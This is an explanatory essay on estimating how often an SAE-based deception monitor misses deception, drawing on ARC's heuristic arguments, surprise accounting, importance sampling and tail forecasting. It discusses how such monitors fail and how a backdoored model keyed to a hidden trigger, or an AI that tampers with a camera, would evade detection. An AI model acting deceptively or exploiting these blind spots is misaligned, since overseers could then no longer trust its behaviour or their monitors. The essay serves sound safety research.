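Such sequences are extremely rare among random inputs, so they hardly affect average accuracy, but someone trying to make the model fail would choose them. The post proposes identifying a simple condition for these extreme sequences, then using probability to estimate how many there are.

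### Are real features independent?

The monitor's estimate jumped because some features occurred with the concept. There is evidence that this happens in real dictionaries. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each by voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, so they could control how often two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B for these sentences.

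Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When a classifier used a small set of SAE features to recognise a concept, it needed at least ten before the benefit of adding more began to diminish. If deception is similarly spread out, several other features will usually be active alongside the monitored one, like the 30 in the example. Whether they raise or lower its reading depends on how their directions overlap with its own.

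Mueller and colleagues also increased the correlation between two concepts in the training sentences. Several methods recovered the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, but above that most got worse, including classifiers trained with the correct labels. The researchers set these correlations themselves, so the experiment does not show how strongly concepts are correlated in ordinary text.

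A further experiment tested effect claims. For each concept, the researchers chose the feature with the most influence on it, raised that feature to five times its highest activation, and measured how strongly the model's final layer represented every concept. They then divided the effect of each concept's own feature on that concept by the combined effect of the features chosen for the other concepts. If each concept responded only to its own feature, this ratio would be very large. The average ratio was between 0.21 and 0.42, depending on the model and SAE. A developer would therefore probably be wrong to presume that changing the deception feature would affect nothing else.

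However, when the researchers changed two features at once, the result was close to the sum of the separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. In this experiment, it would therefore have been wrong to presume that a feature had no effect on other concepts, but reasonable to add the effects of two features without checking for an interaction.

SAE training can also create dependence that the language model doesn't have. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from five orthogonal true features, with two active on average. An SAE that could use two features per input learned all five correctly. They then started the SAE from the correct answer but allowed it only 1.8 features per input on average. During training, four of its learned features each absorbed part of the fifth, with a positive sign if the features tended to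 occur together and a negative sign if they tended to exclude each other.

This happens because mixing correlated features reduces the reconstruction error when the SAE has too few active features to describe an input. In a larger example with 50 true features, of which 11 were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the SAE to five active features. Its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit, so training favoured the wrong dictionary.

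They conclude from tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from artificial data, because nobody knows the true features of real models. It relies on a measure that identified the right number of active features in the artificial data. In the language models, classifiers built on SAE features worked best at the number this measure indicated.

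If the monitored feature's encoder weights mix concepts in the same way, interference from features that usually accompany deception will push the reading up, and interference from features that usually exclude it will push the reading down. On familiar text, such as the developer's own data, the upward pushes would make misses rarer than the estimated 3 in 10 million. But after release, deception might occur in unusual text alongside many features that normally exclude it. These would all push the reading down together, so misses could be far more common than estimated.

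### The no-coincidence principle

An estimate's reliability is limited by how well one has searched for structure. ARC hopes to reach robust conclusions by searching so thoroughly that it is unlikely to miss a pattern large enough to matter. This relies on such patterns having reasons that somebody could find, an assumption ARC researchers call the no-coincidence principle. It holds that if a program behaves in a way that would be an enormous coincidence for a random function, something about the program's structure explains why.

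For example, suppose a program reads 20 bits and outputs five. A random function would avoid the output 00000 on all of the roughly one million inputs with a probability of about 1 in $10^{14{,}458}$, so if the program never outputs 00000, chance is not a believable explanation. The program's last step might always set the final bit to 1. Or the final bit might depend on only three of the input bits, which leaves eight cases, and it would be 1 in all eight by chance with a probability of 1 in 256.

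The principle also gives a reason to want a system that handles both proofs and probability. One part of a program might always output 0 because of a theorem, while another behaves like a random scrambler of its input. Explaining the whole program would require a proof for the first part and a statistical estimate for the second. Ordinary logic does not allow a best guess about the scrambler, and ordinary statistics has no rules for combining such a guess with a proof.

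The most general form of the principle is almost certainly false or impossible to prove. Some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given system of axioms, and a program could depend on one of them. Cryptography poses a more practical problem because a program can have a property for a simple reason that nobody can find without a secret key. The principle may still hold for most programs and networks that people care about, much as logic remains useful although it is incomplete. But it offers little protection against models whose reasoning is cryptographically hidden.

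For the monitor, the principle suggests that if at least 76 of the 100 shifts often point down together, there is a reason for it in the network or its inputs. A developer who has searched well and found no such reason has some grounds for trusting the estimate. The principle does not specify how long a good search would take. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which studies networks with random weights, describes trained networks as a key challenge. It suggests that identifying the relevant structure will probably require access to the training history for trained networks, and to the selection process for networks chosen adversarially.

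### Misleading arguments

A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. Someone proves that the first is +1, and the estimate rises to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Christiano and colleagues accept that this will sometimes happen by chance, and that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some.

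The monitor example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 40 features accompany the concept, of which 30 push down, as before, and ten push up.

| Arguments the developer considers | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3 in 10 million |
| Only the ten upward features | 1 in 8 billion |
| Only the 30 downward features | 0.8 percent |
| Both groups | 5 in 100,000 |

A company that wanted its monitor to look safe could report only the ten upward features. Everything in its argument would be true, but its estimate would be about 400,000 times lower than the estimate from both groups.

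Christiano and colleagues reply that a good argument should be robust, meaning that once the estimator has received it, no further arguments, however misleading, should change the estimate much. They think the case for twin primes meets this standard, since any major revision would be an important and surprising discovery in number theory. They propose to test candidate estimators on many such examples, including a set withheld from the designers.

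The estimate for the monitor falls far short of this standard. One observation about 30 features changed it by a factor of nearly 30,000, and looking for features that often occur together is an obvious first check. A robust argument would need to account for every large group of features that accompany the concept. It would be more convincing if it came from people with an incentive to find the groups that push downward.

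### The lack of a complete formal system

No known estimator satisfies all the proposed requirements, so there is no agreed way to decide which heuristic arguments are valid. Two careful people could reach different estimates from the same facts.

One reply is that informal heuristic arguments already work well in mathematics. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) samples from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judges that a convincing heuristic argument could be found for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. The paper warns against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard there was no way to rule out bias in these judgments or check how easily someone could argue for a false conclusion.

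Another reply is to begin with simpler problems. The 2022 paper proposes logic circuits, but presuming independence can give wrong estimates even for these. In one circuit with three inputs, treating all the gates as independent gives a 30/64 probability that the output is 1. The true probability is 2/8, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. More recent work by ARC includes *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks. The goal is to estimate a network's accuracy by deduction from its structure, without drawing conclusions from individual examples.

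The lack of a general theory matters little for a calculation as simple as the monitor's, because anyone can list the assumptions and check the arithmetic. It matters more when arguments overlap. If one argument is that a group of features occurs together in fiction, and another is that some of the same features occur together in dialogue, the developer needs a rule for combining them without counting the same effect twice. Arguments about a neural network are likely to have many such overlaps.

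### The lack of an error bound

An estimate of 3 in 10 million is how often a miss would occur if the signs were independent, and it does not include the chance that they aren't. Christiano and colleagues make this distinction for consecutive primes, where the method assigned a probability of 1 to a false conclusion.

The chance of overlooking structure can easily be the larger concern. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an unnoticed group of features has the same effect as the 30 in the example. The overall probability of a miss is then at least 1 percent of 0.8 percent, or about 8 in 100,000. This is nearly 300 times the estimate, and it depends almost entirely on the developer's judgement about what they might have overlooked.

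ARC's main reply is that the alternative is often a proved bound too weak to be useful, such as a guarantee that the monitor catches at least 0 percent of deception, and that a best guess is more useful. That is a fair reason to calculate the estimate, but not to treat it as a bound.

Testing can also catch large errors. If the true miss rate were 0.8 percent, the chance of seeing no misses in 373 deceptive inputs would be only about 5 percent. A sample this small can therefore reveal a problem as large as the one caused by the 30 features, if it comes from the right distribution. It could not distinguish a miss rate of 3 in 10 million from one of 3 in 100,000.

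In principle, an estimate is easier to update than a sample when the inputs change. If the developer learns that certain features will occur together more often after release, they can recalculate without collecting new examples of deception. But they need a description of which features occur together in the new text, and we have only examples of real text, not a formula for its distribution. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* lists this as another open problem, as its methods start from input distributions with a known mathematical form.

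## Surprise accounting as a measure of explanation

The estimate for the deception monitor rose by a factor of nearly 30,000 after someone pointed out 30 features. A developer would like to know whether more such discoveries remain or whether the search for structure has gone far enough. In 2024 ARC proposed surprise accounting, a score that bears on this question by measuring, in bits, how much of a phenomenon is still attributed to coincidence.

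An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $-\log_2 p$ bits. One coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row, with a probability of 1 in 1,024, have a surprise of 10 bits. The score adds two such quantities:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation}.$$

Surprise accounting adds two terms. The first counts everything that has to be true of the system for the explanation to fit, weighting each item by how unlikely it was. The second is the improbability that remains once someone accepts the explanation. A lower total is better. The terms correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but they are measured in the same unit, so a researcher can tell whether a longer explanation is worth its extra length. By this measure, ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation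 of a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves each pass these inputs through seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some wires, and a final gate combines the two results. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

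| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so 256 TRUE outputs cost 256 bits.

The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so noticing that it is an OR adds 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so each TRUE output then adds only $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415, bits of surprise.

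The NOT gates are less obviously useful. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. For the eight pairs of wires at the inputs, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT gate. For the seven later pairs, both wires have one or neither does. These 15 coincidences each add 1 bit of surprise to the explanation. They make the paired wires exact opposites at the start. After a layer of gates, the opposition survives if the two matching gates are different, and on average it disappears if they are the same. If the choice of AND or OR is random, the correlation therefore halves at each of the three layers, from −1 to −0.125. The two inputs to the final OR are then both FALSE about 22 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. Including the NOT gates in the explanation therefore adds 15 bits of surprise and removes 15.08.

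The pattern becomes useful once somebody notices that every AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and vice versa. The seven pairs add 7 bits of surprise. By De Morgan's laws, negating every input and swapping AND with OR negates the output, so the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. Since one half is always TRUE, the final OR is always TRUE.

Only the explanation in the last row is a proof. The second row gives each input a 25 percent chance of producing FALSE, so from that row alone we would expect 64 FALSE outputs, and from the third row we would expect 56. The last row uses every gate and assumes no independence, so no FALSE can occur. Zero remaining surprise does not by itself make an explanation a proof, because a heuristic estimate can assign a probability of 1 to something false, as the estimate for consecutive primes did. ARC also does not expect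 the best explanation always to be a proof. For a cryptographic hash function, it may be impossible to do better than treating the output as random.

The example also shows why good explanations can be hard to find. The NOT pattern alone improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, and the AND/OR pattern alone would not improve it. A search that kept only immediate, sizeable gains would stop at 107.25 bits.

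### How low the total should go

ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the phenomenon. Jacob Hilton, who wrote the post for ARC, built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its negation. This fixed 23 binary choices: seven gates, 15 pairs of wires and the final OR. The best explanation also has a total surprise of 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect one with a lower total.

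ARC counts a neural network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. The smallest network that ARC describes in detail from its *AlgZoo* collection has ten parameters. It takes two numbers and outputs the position of the second largest, with an error about once in 13,000 tries.

To explain the network's accuracy, ARC's researchers checked the signs of all ten parameters and whether four of them were larger than 1 in size, which took 14 bits. The network follows a linear formula within each of several regions of inputs. In four regions, the researchers checked which of two coefficients was larger, which added 4 bits. In two others, they found the coefficients equal to within 1 part in 2,048, which added 11 bits per region. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left to explain because the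 calculation is essentially exact. Training probably had to make the coefficients in those two regions nearly equal, so 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training.

Checking regions one by one soon adds too much surprise, because their number grows exponentially with depth. The total would then exceed the number of bits in the weights, which is the most that training could have selected. ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but despite substantial effort it has not fully understood one with 432.

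The larger network finds the second-largest of ten numbers, using 16 neurons. The researchers worked out roughly what five of the neurons compute, including the largest number so far and the largest number when one particular entry is left out. If the entry left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest number. They used this idea to build a network by hand that was 99 percent accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and the approximations introduce errors that nobody has accounted for. The researchers could not use what they knew to adequately estimate the trained network's accuracy, which is 95.3 percent. A developer could likewise label several features correctly and still have no explanation of the behaviour they contribute to.

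### Scoring a rule for one feature

As a hypothetical example of how surprise accounting might apply to an SAE feature, suppose the feature fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens. If the developer knows only that 1 percent of tokens activate it, the surprise is 6.64 bits for each token where it fires and 0.0145 bits for each token where it doesn't, or about 808 bits in total.

Someone then proposes that the feature fires on four particular words. Specifying each word from a vocabulary of 32,768 takes 15 bits, so the rule takes 60. The four words account for 120 tokens, and the feature fires on 90 of them. Recording which 90 takes about 97 bits. The other 10 firings are scattered among the remaining 9,880 tokens, and recording their positions takes about 114 bits. The remaining surprise is therefore about 211 bits. Adding the 60 bits for the rule gives a total of about 271, which is 537 fewer than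 without the rule.

A list of the positions of all 100 firings would leave no surprise, but it would take about 803 bits to write down, which is hardly better than having no explanation. A ten-word rule comes closer to the four-word rule. Suppose it takes 150 bits to state and picks out 130 tokens, including 98 of the 100 firings. Its total is about 282 bits, so the four-word rule still has a lower total, even though it misses ten firings and the ten-word rule misses only two. The score weights a bit of length and a bit of error equally, but someone relying on the rule might care much more about the errors.

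### Describing a pattern and explaining it

This calculation scores a description of data by minimum description length, a principle for choosing the model that gives the shortest combined encoding of the model and the data. ARC notes that surprise accounting is also very similar to the Bayesian information criterion, which likewise adds a penalty for free parameters to a penalty for poor fit.

Given the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, minimum description length would select the model "always TRUE", which is much simpler than the circuit. Surprise accounting has to explain why these particular gates always produce TRUE, so it cannot replace the circuit with something simpler.

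An explanation of the feature would have to show why the network's weights push the reading above the threshold on those four words. Part of the explanation might be that each word's embedding overlaps strongly with the feature's encoder direction. If random weights would produce such an overlap one time in 1,000, each overlap adds about 10 bits of surprise. The explanation would also have to cover the 30 tokens on which the words appear but the feature does not fire, perhaps because of neighbouring words. Such an explanation takes far more work than finding the four words, but it is a better basis for predicting what the feature will do on unfamiliar text, because it identifies what the firing depends on.

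The usual scores for feature descriptions, including those that Heap and colleagues used, measure only prediction. The four-word rule would score well because it finds 90 percent of the firings, and 75 percent of the tokens it picks are right. Its accuracy is 99.6 percent, though a rule that the feature never fires would reach 99 percent. Testing on fresh text lowers the score of a memorised list, and so does a penalty for length. But neither method uses the network's weights, so the description of a feature that responds only to vocabulary could score well on both, even if the weights were random.

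### The choice of reference class

Noticing the OR gate counts as 1 bit only because ARC assumed that the gate could have been an AND or an OR. This set of alternatives, with their probabilities, is the reference class. Hilton concedes that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to formalizing the method.

The choice can change how explanations rank. If all 16 possible two-input logic gates were equally likely, noticing the final OR would take 4 bits, for a total of 110.25. The NOT pattern would still take 15 bits, but it would no longer help predict the output, because choosing gates at random from all 16 kinds removes the correlation completely. Its total would be 125.25 bits, making it clearly worse than the OR explanation instead of slightly better. The full explanation would take 47 bits instead of 23 and would still be the best by a wide margin.

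Large differences can therefore persist after a change of reference class when small ones do not. The problem is worse for descriptions in words, because the developer can choose the vocabulary. If the four words make up one entry in a list of 1,024 topics, the same rule takes 10 bits instead of 60. Someone who favoured a label could reduce its bit count by choosing a list that contains it.

Hilton wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, and perhaps some that don't correspond to a precise probability distribution. In October 2024, four months after the original post, ARC still described surprise accounting as "an informal framework with many missing details".

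### A ranking, not a failure rate

The circuit example begins with a fact established by checking every input, but the developer of a real network has only a sample of inputs. Hilton suggests finding the best explanation of the network's behavior on the sample and using it to predict the network's behavior on other inputs.

This can work well. Suppose someone tries 50 of the circuit's inputs and gets TRUE each time. The OR explanation then has a total of 21.8 bits, slightly less than the full explanation's 23 bits. Once 54 inputs have been tried with the same result, the full explanation has the lower total, and it correctly predicts TRUE for the remaining 202.

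Surprise accounting works less well when failures are rare. Suppose the developer tests the deception monitor on 100 deceptive inputs and it never misses. If all the shifts are independent, this result has almost no surprise. Now suppose that 30 of the features actually push the reading down together, which makes the miss rate 0.8 percent. A clean run of 100 still has a probability of about 45 percent. Naming the 30 features takes about 85 bits, and accepting that they push down together makes the clean run 1.2 bits more surprising. The independent account therefore scores better, although it underestimates the miss rate by a factor of nearly 30,000.

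ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises the same concern about training, which usually maximises average performance and can fail to control rare but very harmful events. Hilton suggests one remedy that resembles fine-tuning. The developer would first find a good explanation of the network's average loss, then adjust that explanation using an objective that concentrates on the rare event. He also expects other objectives may suit rare events better than surprise accounting.

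A total of 271 bits can show that one explanation leaves less to coincidence than another, provided that both use the same data and reference class, but it can't be converted into a miss rate. A failure probability requires a separate calculation based on the explanation, and a low total doesn't limit the error in that calculation.

### What the search should explain

Nobody could write an explanation of a large network by hand. ARC's 2024 plan was to start with a generic explanation with many adjustable parameters and tune them by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, to minimize the total surprise. The tuning would happen while the network was being trained, so that the explanation could account for how training shaped the network, including any backdoors.

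It might be too late to explain a network once training is over. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each structure as training adds it.

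David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that such a search would focus on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but contains no theory connecting the two. If the search discovered gravity, its explanation of the model would improve, even though the model doesn't represent gravity. The search could use all its compute on physics and never reach the part of the model responsible for deception.

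Some facts also have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so the search has to accept this as a regularity in the data. But a search that also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as a regularity won't explain why the model behaves well. Matolcsi sees no clear way to decide which regularities the search should accept.

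He raises a similar concern about explanations that appeal to goals. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and the security camera always shows the diamond in place. A very short explanation is that the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond. That explanation is true of both an AI that protects the diamond and one that steals it and tampers with the camera.

ARC calls the first of these problems capacity allocation. In October 2024 ARC listed it as unsolved and suggested rewarding an explanation's quality only where it is relevant to potentially catastrophic behaviour. ARC has since moved towards explaining the entire network. In its later *Competing with sampling*, an explanation can be about as long as the network's weights and must help answer randomly chosen questions about the network. If there were only one question, the explanation could simply state the answer. With this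 approach, the search doesn't require deciding in advance which behaviours matter.

Such an explanation can also leave out accidental details. Suppose only ten input bits affect a circuit, and it happens to output 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation only needs to identify the ten bits, because a computer can then check the combinations directly.

ARC is willing to learn facts about the world from samples, but what the model does with those facts would still need an explanation based on its weights. This is because training has heavily optimised the weights to look good to people, and may have optimised them to deceive people, while nothing has optimised the world in that way. ARC researchers also expect a search that prefers simple regularities to reject "the model always behaves well", because stating exactly what that means for a particular model is about as complicated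 as describing the model.

These replies make the plan clearer, but there is little evidence yet that it works. ARC acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying structure and using it in an estimate. It has also spent very little time on real-world data. Matolcsi gives the full plan almost no chance of success, and reports that his former colleagues usually put the chance at 10 to 20 percent.

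### Activation models and causal scrubbing

To use the score on a real network, researchers need a set of possible explanations and a way to count the bits needed to specify each one. An explanation could be an activation model, which is a probability distribution over the network's internal activations. A simple version treats all activations as independent by default and carries their averages and variances forward from layer to layer. An explanation is then a list of pairs of activations whose covariance the calculation should also track.

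Researchers could assign a number of bits to the list in several ways. They could count the pairs on it, measure how far it changes the default distribution, or measure the extra computing time. In ARC's circuit, the first two methods give the same number of bits, but nobody has shown that they agree for neural networks.

Computing time matters because the shortest explanation can be useless in practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing network, learned entirely by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce it exactly. This explanation takes very few bits, but using it would require repeating the whole of training. ARC tentatively proposes adding longer programs that run faster.

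An activation model could take fewer bits to specify if it used SAE features instead of neurons. Neurons are often strongly correlated, so an accurate model has to include the correlations between many pairs. If features are closer to independent, it can include fewer. But the dictionary is then part of the explanation, and its bits count too. A Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,400 features for a layer with 2,304 dimensions has roughly 75 million weights in its encoder and decoder. Even at one bit per weight, it would have to save 75 million bits elsewhere to offset its own length, though the same dictionary could serve many explanations.

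Activation models that go layer by layer can also lose important information. Suppose one layer scrambles an input, and the next scrambles the same input again and checks that the results match, which they always do. If the activation model treats each scrambled bit as random and doesn't track how it depends on the input, it gives a match a probability of only one half.

Another approach builds on causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about which parts of a network matter. Researchers treat the network as a set of separate paths from input to output and replace the input with a random example on the paths that supposedly don't matter. The hypothesis passes if the network's behaviour survives. To measure surprise, they can instead start with a random example on every path and add bits for each path that needs the real input. With a dataset of 1,024 examples, specifying the real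 input takes 10 bits per path. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the calculation soon requires a lot of compute.

Both ways of assigning surprise are tentative, and searching for the lowest total can hide changes that a monitor should detect. Suppose a behaviour depends on three components. The first produces it, the second suppresses it, and the third cancels the second. The explanation with the lowest total surprise includes only the first component, because the other two cancel out. If a fourth component takes the third's place on an unusual input, the behaviour still occurs and the explanation still fits, so a monitor based on that explanation will not detect the change.

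## Estimating failures too rare to sample

A developer cannot determine how often a very rare failure will occur from a score in bits or from a test sample of practical size. A failure that affects one input in a billion will probably not turn up in 100 million tests, but a model that answers billions of requests may well produce it.

ARC uses an example to show how understanding a system could help estimate the probability of a rare failure. A detector flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one output in a million, and the three are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Plain sampling would need about $10^{18}$ outputs to estimate it. A developer who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each condition's probability from about a million outputs and multiply the results, using about 3 million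 outputs in total.

Those 3 million outputs cannot show that the conditions are independent. If one in 1,000 outputs that meet the first condition also met the other two, the probability of meeting all three would be $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate. But only about three of the 3 million outputs would meet the first condition, far too few to reveal the connection. Evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the model and its inputs.

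### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

Importance sampling makes rare failures common in the sample and then corrects for having done so. The developer draws inputs from a distribution $Q$ that favours failures, instead of the distribution $P$ on which the monitor will run, and weights each failure by the ratio of its two probabilities:

$$\Pr_{P}(\text{miss}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}[\text{miss}]\;\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

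If the deception monitor's 100 signs are independent, at least 76 point down, causing a miss, about once in 11 million draws. If the sampler instead makes each sign point down 76 percent of the time, about half of the draws are misses. To correct for the changed odds, a miss with exactly 76 signs down counts as one 1.5-millionth of a miss. With 1,000 such draws, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percent. Plain sampling would need more than 2 billion draws to match that.

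The calculation needs a formula for $P$, which nobody has for real text, and a $Q$ that covers every way of failing. If half of all failures were of a kind that $Q$ almost never produces, the estimate would usually be about half the true rate, and the sample would show no sign of the error.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared importance sampling with a second approach, activation extrapolation. They used both to estimate how often the top prediction of a language model with one, two or four layers would be a particular token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions with independent tokens, so $P$ had a formula. They ran each model about 4 billion times to measure the token probabilities, then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a computing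 budget equal to 65,536 model runs, in which even the most common targets would probably not appear.

One importance-sampling method used gradients to find tokens that push the model towards the target output, and sampled those tokens more often. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that came closer to producing that output.

Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs instead of searching for failing ones. It fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the probability of the rare event from the tail. The simpler version assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a normal distribution. The other version splits the model's final activation vector into two parts and presumes that they are independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4 billion combinations.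 ARC's three-condition example makes the same saving, also by presuming independence.

Importance sampling performed best, and both approaches beat plain sampling. ARC has kept looking for alternatives because importance sampling works only if someone can find inputs that make the model fail. For example, a model could behave well until somebody shows it the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, and no feasible search would find that input. ARC wants to be able to train this behaviour out of a model without factoring the number.

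### Forecasts from the worst cases in a sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a test to the riskiest ones in a much larger deployment. A language model chooses its words at random, so each query has some probability $p$ of producing a given bad answer. The researchers estimate $p$ for each test query, which can show that one query is more likely to produce the bad answer than another even if neither has ever done so.

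They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. They then assume that the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls off exponentially at the high end, in proportion to $e^{-a\psi}$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, supports this for a broad class of distributions. The highest score among $n$ queries is one that about a share $1/n$ of queries exceed, so the largest probability $p_{\max}$ follows

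$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-1/a}.$$

The researchers fit the line to the highest-scoring test queries and extend it. Suppose $1/a$ is 0.1 and the worst of 1,000 test queries has a probability of $10^{-8}$. Each thousandfold increase in $n$ halves the exponent, so the worst of a million queries should have a probability of about $10^{-4}$, and the worst of a billion about $10^{-2}$. In the researchers' tests, this method predicted behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had used for the fit.

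A developer could fit the lowest readings of the deception monitor in a similar way. The forecast would work if the worst inputs in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst inputs in the test, but not if they are of a different kind. Suppose a group of 30 downward-pushing features becomes active on one deceptive input in 10,000. A test on 1,000 inputs has a 90 percent chance of containing none of these, and the fitted line would then accurately describe only inputs on which the group is inactive. A model that changes its behavior only when given the factors of RSA-2048 is the extreme case, since ordinary queries reveal nothing about the trigger.

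### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC set itself a standard, the matching sampling principle, for estimates that don't depend on finding or observing failures. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on an input made up of a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. For the monitor, $c$ might be the opening of a conversation and $x$ the rest, and the output might be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

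The principle claims that every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and that every setting of the weights has an explanation $\pi$, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights themselves. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator has to meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
- Its error satisfies
$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)])^2\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
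- It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator can take roughly as long as 10,000 runs and has to be at least as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples.

Without a context, the explanation could just be the network's average output. A random context prevents this. With a 100-bit context there are about $10^{30}$ averages, too many to list in an explanation the size of the network, so the explanation has to describe something that helps estimate all of them. ARC does not require a good estimate for every context, because a context could encode an arbitrary program for the network to run, and no explanation written beforehand could cover all programs.

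*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* and the 2025 post both endorse a broad form of this idea, that for any method of estimation, some mechanistic method can match it, given enough information about where the weights came from. The paper draws the bold consequence that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two programs' strategies, without having them play.

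For rare failures, however, matching sampling is a very weak requirement. If a failure has probability $10^{-18}$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the inequality allows a typical error of $10^{-11}$, ten million times the failure's probability. An estimate of zero would meet the requirement for any event much rarer than one in 10,000, because 10,000 samples would usually give zero too.

ARC asks only that a mechanistic method match sampling, because on some networks no method can do much better. If the answer depends on 1,024 effectively random values and there is time to check 512, a careful method can do only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method good enough for these hard cases would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure to exploit. The principle does not imply this, so the case for using it on rare failures depends on results.

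### What "mechanistic" excludes

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a simple argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would estimate the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at about 0.0001 (100 divided by about a million), because it has no structural reason to extend the result to the other inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimator can give the right answer once it has that explanation.

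The rule covers parts of a network as well as the whole. In an essay giving his own view, one ARC researcher says that if two neurons' activations are correlated over 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general. The estimator may choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't assume the unexamined cases are similar. He also describes the aim as breaking a network into pieces that are too simple to be deceptive and cannot conspire with one another.

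This limits how anyone could use a sparse autoencoder. Its dictionary could be part of an explanation, because it provides candidate directions for describing the activations. But a table of how often each pair of features was active together in test text would not be enough. An estimator would have to derive those frequencies from the weights and a description of the text.

The boundary is unclear even for simple calculations. In one experiment, ARC estimated the average of a smooth curve by evaluating it at 100 chosen points. ARC concedes that this step arguably counts as sampling and leaves the question open.

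### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's most developed mechanistic method passes a summary of the activations through the network, one layer at a time. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. They can also reflect some relations that covariances miss, such as the one between two coin flips and a record of whether the flips match.

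The method applies to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies an activation function such as ReLU to each entry of the result.

1. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so every other cumulant is zero.
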